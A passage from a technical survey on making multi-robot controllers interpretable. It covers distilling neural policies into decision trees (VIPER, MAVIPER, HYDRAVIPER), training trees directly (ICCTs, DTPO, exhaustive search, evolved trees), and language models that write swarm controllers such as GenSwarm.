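DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) use a small constructed problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* to show how misleading this can be. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor that extends 100 steps each way. A hatch one step before the left end holds a prize of 303 points, and the right end holds a prize of, say, 302.5 points. The teacher drives left and takes the hatch. A student that always drives left agrees with the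 teacher in 100 of its 101 decisions but misses the hatch and earns nothing, while a student that always drives right agrees only in its last decision but earns 302.5 points.

Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore uses the teacher's value estimates as well as its actions. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and the teacher controls it from then on. V(s) is the same quantity for the teacher's own choice of action. The weight of a state is

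w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions *a*. It measures how much the worst possible action would cost.

VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for a number of episodes and record every state with the teacher's action.
2. Compute the weight of every state recorded so far.
3. Draw a new training set from these records, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
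4. Train a tree on the new set with CART.
5. Run this tree, label the states it visits with the teacher's actions, add them to the records and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, return the tree that scored best in test runs.

For example, a robot on open floor might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with values of 10 and 9.5. The weight of that state is the difference, 0.5. A robot at a doorway might be able to wait or drive into an oncoming robot, with values of 10 and −40. The weight is then 50, so VIPER draws the doorway state 100 times as often as the open-floor state. Even if the records contain 99 open-floor states for every doorway state, doorways make up about half of the new training set. With the original records, CART might never choose a test that recognises doorways for a small tree, because the test would affect only 1% of them. With the new set,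 the tree uses its few tests on doorways and may pass obstacles on the wrong side, losing half a point each time.

With more than two actions, the weight can overstate the loss from a mistake. If the values are 10, 9.9 and −40, the weight is again 50, although a tree that chooses the second-best action loses only 0.1. The weight also depends on the teacher's value estimates, which may be poor in states the teacher rarely visited. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities as values, so a state gets a high weight if the teacher gives some action a very low probability.

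Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on the video game Pong, using the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as observations. To reach the perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) and DAgger one of 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes. Balancing a pole on a moving cart required only one test. The tree for a simulated running robot, which has to set its joint forces continuously, had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below its teacher (4,014 against 4,189).

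VIPER was designed to produce trees that software can verify, and a tree of 769 nodes serves that purpose well. But a tree that size is too large for a person to follow, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues, so a designer who wants a readable copy has to limit the tree's depth, which may lower its score.

### Trees that meet other trees

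The simplest way to extend VIPER to a team is to run it once for each robot while the others keep their networks. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, call this IVIPER. It suits a team in which only one robot will switch to a tree. If all of them switch, each tree has been trained alongside competent networks but must work with other trees.

An invented doorway shows the problem. Robots A and B arrive from opposite sides, and exactly one of them is carrying an item. The networks have learned that the carrier goes first. When A is the carrier, the team's values are as follows:

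| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8 | 9 |
| **A goes** | 10 | −40 |

IVIPER computes A's weight with B's network action held fixed. If A is the carrier, B waits, and going is worth 10 to A while waiting is worth 8, so the weight is 2. If B is the carrier, B goes, and waiting is worth 10 to A while going is worth −40, so the weight is 50. When both cases are equally common, 96% of A's doorway examples are labelled "wait". A small tree will probably wait in every doorway without testing which robot is the carrier. This works in training, because B's network drives through if A waits. But B's tree has learned the same rule for the same reason, so two trees in a doorway wait for each other indefinitely. The value of 8 for a double wait doesn't reflect this deadlock, because it is calculated as if the networks take over again one step later.

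MAVIPER trains the trees together. In each round, all robots run their current trees, so a stand-off in the doorway adds many examples to the data in which the carrier should go. The trees then grow in turns, one level at a time. Before adding a level to A's tree, the algorithm uses provisional trees, trained to full depth, to predict what the other robots' finished trees will do in each recorded situation. It drops situations in which too few of the robots would act correctly, on the grounds that one correct action is of little use when the rest of the team is wrong.

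MAVIPER also changes the weight by averaging over everything the partners might do. In the doorway, A's weights are then 1 and 25, so "wait" dominates as strongly as before. Any improvement there would have to come from the shared runs and the filter.

Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in simple two-dimensional simulations, with trees of depth 2, 4 and 6 and ten training runs for each method. In one test, two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. IVIPER's defenders mostly based their decisions on the position of the real target, so they tended to leave the other one open. They also made it easier for the adversary to infer which target was real. MAVIPER's defenders usually divided the targets between them. Against a range of adversaries, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes on average, and MAVIPER's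 in 77%. When Milani and colleagues removed either the prediction step or the new weight from MAVIPER, the defenders did worse, especially as a pair.

### HYDRAVIPER's shared sample

MAVIPER is slow because it keeps training provisional trees while it grows the final ones. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) presents HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the team when it chooses training examples rather than when it grows the trees.

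The algorithm uses one weight for the whole team. It averages the value estimates of all team members, then subtracts the average for the worst joint action from the average for the teachers' joint action. In the doorway, the best joint action is worth 10 and the worst −40, so the weight is 50 for both robots, whichever of them is carrying. "Wait" and "go" then each make up half of A's doorway examples. A tree that always waits would be wrong in half of them, so the test "carrying?" becomes worth including. CART can train each tree separately on the shared sample, without provisional trees.

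HYDRAVIPER also saves simulation runs. IVIPER and MAVIPER collect the same number of episodes in every round, including the early ones, when the trees still perform poorly. After its first round, HYDRAVIPER counts the examples whose weight is close to zero, which are situations where the team's actions hardly matter. It then runs only enough new episodes to replace them. If each episode has 25 steps and 260 examples have near-zero weight, it runs 11 episodes. This leaves more episodes for later rounds, when the trees resemble the final ones.

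After 100 rounds there are 100 candidate sets of trees, and the algorithm has to find the best from noisy test scores. Giving each candidate 50 runs would waste many of them on obviously bad trees. HYDRAVIPER treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. It first runs every candidate a few times and then gives each further run to the candidate with the highest value of

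average score + √(c ln B / n)

where B is the total number of test runs, n is the number this candidate has had, and c sets how much uncertainty counts. A candidate gets more runs if it has done well or if its score is still uncertain. With 5,000 test runs, the published formula spends 18 on each candidate and leaves 3,200 for the promising ones. With 1,500, the smallest number in the two-dimensional tests, the initial 15 runs per candidate use up everything, so there is nothing left to direct.

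Computing the shared weight takes more computation as the team grows, because the algorithm has to evaluate every joint action to find the worst one. Seven traffic lights had 1,944 joint actions, which is manageable, but the 20 carrying robots have about 95 trillion. Chen and colleagues therefore split large teams into groups of neighbours and compute the weight within each group. Splitting the seven lights into groups of three and four left at most 72 joint actions per group and cut training time by 20%, without a loss of performance. Five groups of four carrying robots would have 625 joint actions each. Unlike traffic lights, however, robots move, so the members of a group may not stay neighbours.

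### What the trees achieved

Chen and colleagues compared the algorithms in four simulated tasks, using trees of depth 4, 100 rounds of training and ten random seeds. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. The defence task has two targets and an adversary. The other two tasks are traffic simulations modelled on real roads in Cologne, with three intersections, and Ingolstadt, with seven. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection and chooses every 20 seconds which lanes may go.

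The table gives average results. The numbers in brackets are training times in seconds, not including the time to train the neural teacher. "Plain copying" means fitting trees to recordings of the teacher.

| Task and measure | Neural teacher | Plain copying | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 221.2 | 160.9 (2,445) | 144.4 (21,189) | 144.5 (206) |
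| Defence, reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.9 (2,017) | 7.7 (11,782) | 7.7 (1,173) |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 137.7 | 22.1 (33,841) | 25.9 (37,504) | 16.7 (13,652) |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 169.4 | 21.5 (75,710) | 24.3 (52,317) | 19.8 (11,204) |

In cooperative navigation, even the best trees had a penalty about 18% higher than the teacher's. MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER reached the same level, but MAVIPER took almost six hours and HYDRAVIPER took three and a half minutes, so HYDRAVIPER is more practical for an engineer who wants to change the observations and try again. With a fifth of the simulation runs, HYDRAVIPER's penalty stayed at 144.8, while MAVIPER's rose to 153.7.

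The traffic results for plain copying illustrate how a copy drifts into situations its teacher rarely faced. The Ingolstadt teacher keeps the queue at about 23, so its recordings probably contain few long queues. Once a copy lets a queue build up, it has few examples to follow, and the average queue reaches 169. Plain copying also lacks the weights, which may explain part of the difference.

Trees of depth 4 worked best in all four tasks, and in cooperative navigation even depth 5 was slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the small simulation budget in this comparison provided too little data to coordinate larger trees. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 tests, so a person can read each tree, but the seven Ingolstadt trees together can have up to 105.

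Chen and colleagues' main comparison reports the effect of replacing the team weight with IVIPER's separate weights in two tasks, cooperative navigation and Cologne, and performance fell in both. The adaptive runs and the bandit mainly made the results more consistent across seeds.

These agents are all simulated, either as points on a plane or as traffic lights. The points have no motors that slip or grippers that drop things. The traffic lights cannot collide, and the controller can correct a poor choice after 20 seconds. A team of seven is also small for swarm robotics, although Chen and colleagues believe it is the largest coordinated team in this line of work so far. The results support distillation as a way of making small trees for small teams, but how such trees perform on physical robots remains untested here.

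### How a student can beat its teacher

In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees kept shorter queues than the network they copied, with 95% confidence intervals of 18.3 to 21.3 for the trees and 21.9 to 24.1 for the network. The paper does not explain this result. IVIPER and MAVIPER did not clearly differ from the network there, and neither did HYDRAVIPER in Cologne.

A student can outscore its teacher only if it sometimes acts differently in ways that help. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) suggests three reasons why decision trees also outscored their teacher in a simulated power grid. The teacher had not finished learning and still chose actions partly at random, while the trees always took the action they rated best. The trees were trained only on states where the grid was under strain, so they did not use their tests on states where little could go wrong.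 Finally, the grid's on/off settings seemed to contain a compact signal for good decisions, which suits a tree's yes/no tests. The paper warns that longer training or a different kind of network might reverse the outcome.

Like the filter in the power-grid study, HYDRAVIPER's weights concentrate the data on states where the action matters. Selection may also help explain why the trees beat their teacher, because the algorithm tests 100 sets of trees and keeps the one with the best score, regardless of how closely it matches the teacher. But IVIPER and MAVIPER also choose from 100 rounds, so selection alone isn't enough to explain the result. The small size of the trees isn't enough either, because plain copying had the same depth limit and did far worse. The teacher had trained for 500 episodes, and a better-trained one might have beaten the trees.

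### Signs of a bad copy

Fidelity alone is a poor guide to how well a copy will perform. The student in the corridor agreed with its teacher in 99% of its decisions and earned no reward, while the Ingolstadt trees must have disagreed with their teacher to beat it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, which copies drone controllers so that software can verify them, measures fidelity on 20,000 examples held back from training. If such examples come from the teacher's own runs, they don't show how the student behaves once it reaches situations outside those runs. The engineer should therefore let the trees control the team, measure fidelity in the situations they reach, and report the team's score as well.

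High fidelity can also mean that the task hardly varies. If the network chooses SEARCH in 90% of steps, a tree that always chooses SEARCH has 90% fidelity. *ReShap* (2026) reports an extreme case in which some game-playing networks used only one action in the recorded runs, and the copied tree shrank to a single leaf. A useful baseline is the fidelity of a tree that always chooses the network's most common action.

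Average fidelity can hide errors that occur when robots in a team meet. Suppose a carrying robot spends 90% of its time alone, where its tree has a fidelity of 99%, and 10% near other robots, where the fidelity is 59%. Its overall fidelity is 95%, but when two such robots meet and their errors are independent, both act as their teachers would only 35% of the time. Reporting fidelity separately for each number of neighbours reveals the drop.

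Milani and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They first gave a tree to one agent while its teammates kept their networks, then gave trees to the whole team, and each time divided the team's performance by that of the all-network team. In cooperative navigation, all the methods did about equally well with a single tree. When every agent had a tree, MAVIPER was clearly ahead at every depth, and IVIPER did no better than plain copying at depths 4 and 6. If each robot's tree does well when its teammates use networks, but the team fails when all the robots use trees, the errors lie in the coordination. An engineer can then read the trees to look for the cause, such as two defenders whose tests all concern the same target.

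The printed tree must also be the one that produced the results. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to depth three for legibility, but its fidelity and scores come from the full trees. The paper discloses this, but a reader who misses the note would credit the shortened tree with the full tree's performance.

A controller can score perfectly in test runs and still fail in rare cases. One of VIPER's 31-node trees never lost in 50 games of a simplified version of Pong. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues traced the error to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and corrected it by adding one test at the top of the tree.

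## Training readable controllers directly

Distillation requires a neural team that already works. Without one, a designer can train the readable controller directly with reinforcement learning. This is hard because most training methods improve a controller by following a gradient, and a yes/no test has no useful gradient.

The tests in a decision tree are hard to train with gradients. Suppose training has to find the threshold in the carrying team's test "more than 3 neighbours?". Moving it from 3.2 to 3.3 doesn't change any robot's answer, because neighbour counts are whole numbers. The reward stays the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. When the threshold reaches 4, all robots with exactly four neighbours switch from SPREAD OUT to SEARCH. Changing which reading to test is just as abrupt, since nothing lies halfway between testing the floor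 colour and counting neighbours. Only the leaves are easy to train. If each leaf holds a probability for every action, those probabilities change smoothly and have ordinary gradients.

### Soft tests and how they harden

One solution is to train with soft tests, which return a probability instead of yes or no:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

x is the list of readings, w holds one weight per reading, b is a threshold, and α sets how steeply the probability of "yes" rises. A soft tree follows both branches and mixes the results. With one test and two leaves, the output is yL₁ + (1 − y)L₂. A small change in any weight changes the output slightly, so gradient-based methods can train the tree. But the tree is very hard to read, because every test combines all the readings and every leaf contributes to every action.

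Engineers therefore harden the tree into ordinary yes/no tests. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two readings, 2 and 3, weights of 2 and 1, and b = α = 1. The soft test computes 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 6, which makes "yes" 99.8% likely. Hardening first drops every reading except the one with the largest weight, which leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, or 95%. It then rounds 95% to a plain "yes". The finished test is whether the first reading is above 0.5.

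Hardening causes no problem for those readings. If they are 0 and 3 instead, the soft test gives "yes" a probability of 88%, but the hardened test outputs "no". Hardening a tree only after training can therefore change its behavior considerably. In a pole-balancing task, Paleja and colleagues' soft tree scored 1,000 points, but its hardened version scored 5.

Interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) act with hard tests throughout training, while the training program computes the gradient as if the tests were soft. This gradient is only approximate, but the rewards come from the same kind of tree that will run on the robot, so the tree needs no conversion after training.

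ICCTs also replace the fixed actions at the leaves with small formulas. A tree with eight fixed leaves can produce only eight steering angles, whereas a formula can adjust the angle continuously. In a tree for landing a simulated spacecraft, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. This leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft is rotating in the positive direction.

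The table shows average scores over five training runs, with the number of leaves in brackets. Higher is better.

| Task | Best of three neural networks | Soft tree | Soft tree hardened after training | ICCT, fixed leaves | ICCT, two readings per leaf | Tree distilled with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 1,000 (2) | 5 (2) | 984 (32) | 1,000 (4) | 777 (32) |
| Spacecraft landing | 299 | 226 (8) | −452 (8) | 192 (32) | 258 (8) | 185 (32) |
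| Lane keeping | 478 | 465 (16) | −43,526 (16) | 374 (16) | 459 (16) | 395 (16) |
| Ring road, one lane | 121.8 | 120.9 (16) | 68.1 (16) | 120.5 (16) | 121.9 (16) | 121.5 (16) |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,240 | 1,248 (16) | 665 (16) | 1,272 (16) | 1,280 (16) | 1,249 (31) |
| Figure-of-eight road | 1,104 | 1,033 (16) | 323 (16) | 1,004 (16) | 1,089 (16) | 1,114 (16) |

With two readings per leaf, the ICCT comes within 5% of the best network in every task except the landing, where it is 13% behind. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage on the multi-lane ring road, but this is over the average of three networks, one of which did badly. The advantage over the best of the three is 3%. They also report that their trees need 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, but that is in comparison with the largest network, which has 83,458. The best network on the ring road had 3,266, about 16 times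 as many as the tree's 205.

In the landing task, trees that are easier to read score lower. With eight leaves, the average score rises from 190 with one reading per leaf to 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight readings. A successful landing requires 200 points. The landing rules quoted above come from a tree with one reading per leaf, which is the easiest version to read and the only one of these with an average below 200.

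All of these results are for a single learning agent. On the one-lane ring road, one trained vehicle smooths traffic among 21 simulated human drivers. It receives the position and speed of every vehicle, which a robot in a swarm normally would not have. Paleja and colleagues also demonstrated a tree with 14 small robot cars, but the tree controlled only one of them. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), Paleja, Chen and colleagues added simulated stretches of two American motorways and a user study, which a later section discusses. They also proved that ICCTs can approximate any control function given enough depth, but the tree required may be too large to read.

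*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approximate gradient for trees with fixed leaves. The trees average about 50 nodes. Marton and colleagues found training unstable, because changing the top test can send many situations down a different path at once. Their method, SYMPOL, therefore collects more experience between updates as the tree improves, and averages the gradient over larger batches. During training, a neural network estimates how good each situation is, but the finished controller doesn't need it, so it doesn't affect readability.

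### Regrowing the tree in every round

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing a gradient through the tree. Their algorithm, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), uses the gradient only to calculate better action probabilities for the situations it has recorded. It then grows a new tree to predict them:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
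2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps.
3. Estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward followed it than a value network expected.
4. In each recorded situation, raise the probability of the chosen action if its advantage was positive and lower it if it was negative.
5. Grow a new tree from scratch to predict these adjusted probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
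6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 1,500 rounds. Every ten rounds, test a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and return the best copy at the end.

In the carrying task, each of the five actions starts with a probability of 20%. If a robot chooses PICK UP on black floor with an advantage of 1, the published formula raises that action's target probability to about 40%, while choosing it on grey floor with an advantage of −1 lowers the target to about 8%. The test "floor black?" separates these two situations, so the next tree is likely to include it. Each round builds a new tree, so a bad test at the top can disappear in the next round.

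Each new tree depends entirely on the latest batch of experience, so if no robot entered the nest during those 10,000 steps, the tree may lack a rule for dropping items. A neural network usually keeps such a rule because each update changes its weights only slightly. Vos and Verwer recommend batches of 50,000 steps for more complex tasks.

One experiment compared DTPO with VIPER, the distillation algorithm from the previous section, on 17 small single-agent tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. DTPO had the higher average score in seven tasks and VIPER in the other ten, though some differences were within the noise. Two neural networks served as references: a deep Q-network (DQN), which was also VIPER's teacher, and a network trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method DTPO is based on.

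| Task (higher is better) | DTPO tree | VIPER tree | DQN | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 494 | 367 | 306 | 493 |
| Holding a pendulum upright | −628 | −207 | −154 | −149 |
| Crossing a dangerous 3D grid | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Crossing a slippery 12 × 12 grid | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Noughts and crosses against random play | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the 3D grid, the DQN never found a way across, so VIPER had no useful policy to copy. On the slippery grid, the DQN did well, but the PPO network almost always failed and DTPO did little better. The choice between VIPER and DTPO therefore depends partly on which kind of training suits the task.

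Vos and Verwer also varied the size of the trees. Four leaves were enough for near-optimal pole balancing and 16 for the pendulum. If the pole starts out hanging down and the controller has to swing it up, the tree needs at least 64 leaves. They could still check parts of a tree for this harder task. Its branches for a cart far to the left and far to the right were mirror images, as they should be in a symmetrical problem.

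### Searching through all small trees

When the trees are small enough, a computer can try them all. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does this for systems that can be simulated, without needing their equations. The designer picks the possible thresholds for each reading, a maximum tree size and the starting states. The search returns the tree that reaches the goal fastest or, in balancing tasks, keeps the system balanced longest.

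For a fixed tree shape with n tests, P possible tests and A actions, there are P^n × A^(n+1) trees. The pole-balancing cart has four readings and two actions. Ten thresholds per reading make 40 possible tests, so three tests give about one million trees and seven give 42 trillion.

The search avoids much of this work by using each run to skip thresholds that would produce the same behavior. Suppose a tree tests "distance at least 1?", and the smallest distance that passed this test during a run was 2.3. A threshold of 2 would give the same answers and therefore the same run, so the search goes straight to 3. The search also stops a run as soon as the tree being tested proves slower than the best one found so far. For pole-balancing trees of depth two, skipping thresholds reduced the number of trees to simulate from 2.2 million to 49,000.

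Using more thresholds per reading usually makes the search slower. In a task where a car has to get up a hill, the search for trees of depth three took 6 seconds with five thresholds per reading and over seven minutes with 20. Pole balancing was an exception, taking 24 minutes with ten thresholds but only 10 seconds with 15. With 15, the search could stop early because it found a tree that kept the pole up for the full 10,000 steps.

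Demirović and colleagues did not compare their trees with neural policies, so their results don't show how much performance is lost by using a small tree. However, their search can prove that no tree with the chosen size and thresholds completes the task from the chosen starting states. By contrast, a low score from automatic modular design could be due to either the size limit or a search that missed a better controller.

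The proof applies only to deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and Demirović and colleagues tested only single agents. A team in which every robot runs the same tree could in principle count as one system, but the proof would not cover Chocolate's robots because they turn for a random number of steps. Giving each robot its own tree would also make the search much larger, since a million candidate trees per robot gives about 10^18 combinations for three robots.

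### When the whole team is learning

Robots that learn together also face nonstationarity, as in the carrying team's increasingly crowded depot. Trees can make it worse because an abrupt change to one robot's tree can invalidate what its teammates have just learned. When the teammates adapt, they change the first robot's training target.

Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work between evolution and reinforcement learning. Grammatical evolution, which builds programs from a designer's list of rules, chooses the tests and leaves the leaves empty. During the simulation, each agent learns which action to take at each leaf. It stores an estimate Q of how much every action is worth there and updates it after each step with Q-learning:

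Q(leaf, a) ← Q(leaf, a) + α [r + γ max Q(next leaf, ·) − Q(leaf, a)]

The agent has just taken action *a* and received reward *r*. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. The update needs no gradient through the tests because they are fixed during the simulation.

Teammates can also change the target in this formula. If r = 1, γ = 0.9 and the best action at the next leaf is worth 3, the estimate moves towards 3.7. If teammates then start to crowd the area and the value of the next leaf drops to 1, the target falls to 1.9, even though the tree and the agent's action are the same. Keeping the tree's tests fixed limits how much can shift at once, but teammates can still change the target.

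Crespi and colleagues test their controllers in a simulated battle between two teams of 12 agents on an 80 × 80 grid. Each agent perceives obstacles and enemies within six cells and also receives some global information. It has ten health points, loses two when an enemy hits it and recovers 0.1 per step. A battle lasts up to 500 steps. Crespi and colleagues score each tree by the 70th percentile of its results. The agents start with random actions at the leaves, so early results are a poor measure of how good the tree's conditions are. Averaging over all battles would lower a good tree's score because of this early phase, and using only the best result would favor lucky trees.

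The study compared three ways to form a team: 12 copies of one tree, several groups that each share a tree, and a separately evolved tree for every agent. Agents with identical copies can still behave differently, because each learns its own actions at the leaves. To understand such a team, a reader has to follow one set of tests but up to 12 sets of actions. In half of the experiments, the initial candidates for evolution included a handwritten tree that checks each direction for enemies and obstacles but does not specify the actions.

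Crespi and colleagues describe the resulting policies as fairly effective in most settings, easy to inspect, and possibly easy to interpret with knowledge of the game. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a neural team of the same size would be. *Towards Interpretable Policies in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, an earlier paper by Crespi, Custode and Iacca on the same battle task, also reports that evolved trees coordinated their actions effectively.

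Later work aims to make the search more efficient. *A coach based quality diversity approach for multi agent interpretable reinforcement learning* introduces a coach agent and uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. Custode and Iacca (2024) name the amount of training required as one of the main limits of interpretable reinforcement learning, and they reduce the number of training episodes with a form of social learning within a group of agents. *BASIL* (2025) also emphasizes variety but evolves compact lists of rules instead of trees.

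### Letting people write part of the controller

A designer can write part of a controller by hand and leave the rest to training. In the carrying team, a person could write the entire decision tree except for the crowding threshold. A robot can have 0 to 19 neighbours, so there are only 20 thresholds to try in the simulator, and the result is as readable as the handwritten version. Vos and Verwer cite earlier work on autonomous driving in which experts specified the tests in a tree and training determined only the values at its leaves.

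Kannapiran, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025), in *Ant-inspired Walling Strategies for Scalable Swarm Separation*, let a neural network make the switches between readable behaviours. Their task is to keep two swarms apart while both spread out over the same area. They took the idea from army ants, some of which stop and form a wall where two trails might cross. Their handwritten state machine has three states:

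```
MOVING   → WALLING  if a robot of the other swarm is close
WALLING  → AVOID    if the timer has run out
AVOID    → MOVING   if the other swarm is beyond the safe distance
```

A robot walks at random in MOVING, stands still in WALLING and steers away from the other swarm in AVOID. A robot that is standing still restarts its timer if a moving robot from its own swarm comes close.

The learned version has four modes: avoid its own swarm, avoid the other swarm, stand still and walk at random. A neural network selects the mode from 21 numbers, which give the distance, direction and swarm of each of the seven nearest robots. During training, the reward depends on how the two swarms are spread out overall. After training, each robot uses only its own readings. A separate safety mechanism, which the network cannot influence, prevents collisions.

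Kannapiran and colleagues measured coverage and mixing using the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the robots in a swarm. Coverage is the area of the hull as a share of the arena. The mixing ratio is the area where the two swarms' hulls overlap, divided by the area they cover together. One stray robot can greatly enlarge its swarm's hull, so a high mixing ratio doesn't always mean that many robots have mixed.

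Each swarm had 30 simulated robots, and most experiments consisted of 100 runs of 5,000 steps. When the swarms started on opposite sides, the learned controller settled in fewer than 250 steps, while the handwritten one needed 400 to 500. When all the robots started in random positions, the learned controller reduced mixing by 40–50% relative to the handwritten one within the first 300 steps. With fewer than 15 robots per swarm, mixing rose sharply, apparently because there were too few robots to form a wall. This result averages only two runs per swarm size.

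The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the network chooses among four modes instead of three states and uses detailed readings from seven neighbours, while the state machine reacts to encounters and a fixed safe distance. Tuning the state machine's timer and distance with an optimiser might have narrowed the gap. All the experiments took place in simulation.

Kannapiran and colleagues' method retains the interpretability of state machines, as they say, but only in its modes. An observer can see that a robot is standing still and knows what that mode does. The reason for choosing it is inside the network, whereas the handwritten version states it in one line. Predicting when a robot will next stand still is therefore as hard as with any other neural policy. Because the network has only four possible outputs, however, its switching rule would be a reasonable candidate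 for distillation into a tree. The later section on real robots covers the reverse arrangement, in which a readable state machine switches between neural behaviours.

### Direct training or distillation

Direct training makes most sense when the teacher performs poorly or when a small tree has to use a different strategy from the teacher's. VIPER's tree could not cross the 3D grid because its teacher couldn't, while DTPO almost matched the better network. Even a good teacher may rely on distinctions that a tree with 15 tests cannot represent. Direct training rewards any strategy that works within the size limit, such as a wide detour that needs only one test. For continuous actions, an ICCT uses formulas in its leaves, which avoids the thousands of nodes that VIPER needed for its running robot.

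The case for direct training is weaker if a good teacher exists. When Paleja and colleagues compared directly trained and distilled trees, both with fixed leaves, the directly trained tree was clearly better at pole balancing and on the ring road with several lanes. The distilled tree was clearly better on the figure-of-eight road, where it also outscored every network. DTPO and VIPER each used about 15 million simulation steps per task, including the training of VIPER's teacher. On a single processor core, DTPO usually finished within two hours and VIPER took up to eight, but most of VIPER's time went into training the teacher. Once a teacher exists, an engineer can make trees of several sizes from it without retraining it, or shrink one tree step by step, as Ringer and Tokic do.

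Another advantage of distillation for teams is that the teachers no longer change, so the correct label for each situation stays the same throughout training. The evidence for distillation is also stronger, because Chen and colleagues compared their trees with neural teams of up to seven agents. However, none of the experiments in this section compares a distilled team with a directly trained one on the same task. An engineer with a working neural team should therefore distil it first, then train a tree of the same depth directly if the distilled version loses too much performance.

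## Having a language model write the controller

Automatic modular design needs a mission score, distillation needs a trained teacher, and direct training needs a reward. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can instead write a controller from a plain description of the task. Nobody can read how the model arrives at its answer, but the model doesn't have to run on the robots. It produces a program, a state machine or a behaviour tree that people and software can inspect before any robot runs it. The robots execute the same text that was inspected, so there is no need to measure its fidelity to a neural policy, as there is with distillation.

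### Writing the rules or making the decisions

A language model can also choose the robots' actions during the mission. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) distinguishes a model that designs a swarm's controllers from one that operates the robots. The operating model receives a robot's readings as text and outputs an action, so its decisions are as hard to read as those of a neural policy.

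In *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots follow an established state machine for foraging but ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, what to do at three points: after delivering an item, after returning empty-handed, and after a minute of unsuccessful searching. The model picks from a short list of options, such as going back to the last find or searching at random. If its answer is late or not on the list, the robot uses the original rule. The robots needed this fallback three times in 53,189 calls.

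The robots collected more than robots running a conventionally tuned version of the state machine in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena size and layout, but that version had been tuned on only one of those combinations. Each call to the language model took 6.6 seconds on average, and a robot made about 21 calls in a 20-minute run.

A person can read this state machine except at the three points where the model decides. The model outputs a reason for each choice, but the reason has no effect on the robot and may be wrong. In the example Li and colleagues print, the reason refers to a setting that is not in the printed prompt.

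### GenSwarm: from an instruction to code

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GenSwarm*, use language models only to write controllers. Their system turns an instruction into Python code in seven steps:

1. A language model extracts constraints from the instruction, such as a minimum distance between robots.
2. It lists the functions the program will need, with only a name and a description for each.
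3. It works out which functions depend on which others, and which constraints each must satisfy.
4. It writes the functions, starting with those that others depend on.
5. It reviews each function against its constraints. A conventional code checker then looks for errors that would stop the program from running, and the model repairs them.
6. The program runs in a simulator. A second model, which can interpret video, judges whether the robots completed the task, and its comments lead to further revisions.
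7. A control computer installs the program on all the robots. A person can ask for changes in plain language.

In one demonstration, the robots had to surround a moving "prey" robot, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of one metre. The system derived six constraints and six functions. One function runs once on the control computer and assigns each robot an angle on the circle, while the other five run on every robot. Someone who reads only the robots' code would therefore miss part of the coordination. When a person suggested a radius of 0.8 metres, the system changed one number. Writing the code took about six minutes, and installing and revising it took about two minutes each.

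The generated code can reach the robots' sensors and motors only through fixed functions. In the 2026 journal version, Ji, Chen and colleagues explain that these functions hide everything more than one metre away and cap the speed, whatever the code requests. The real robots had no cameras and got their readings from an indoor tracking system. When the researchers added noise to these readings, performance declined gradually.

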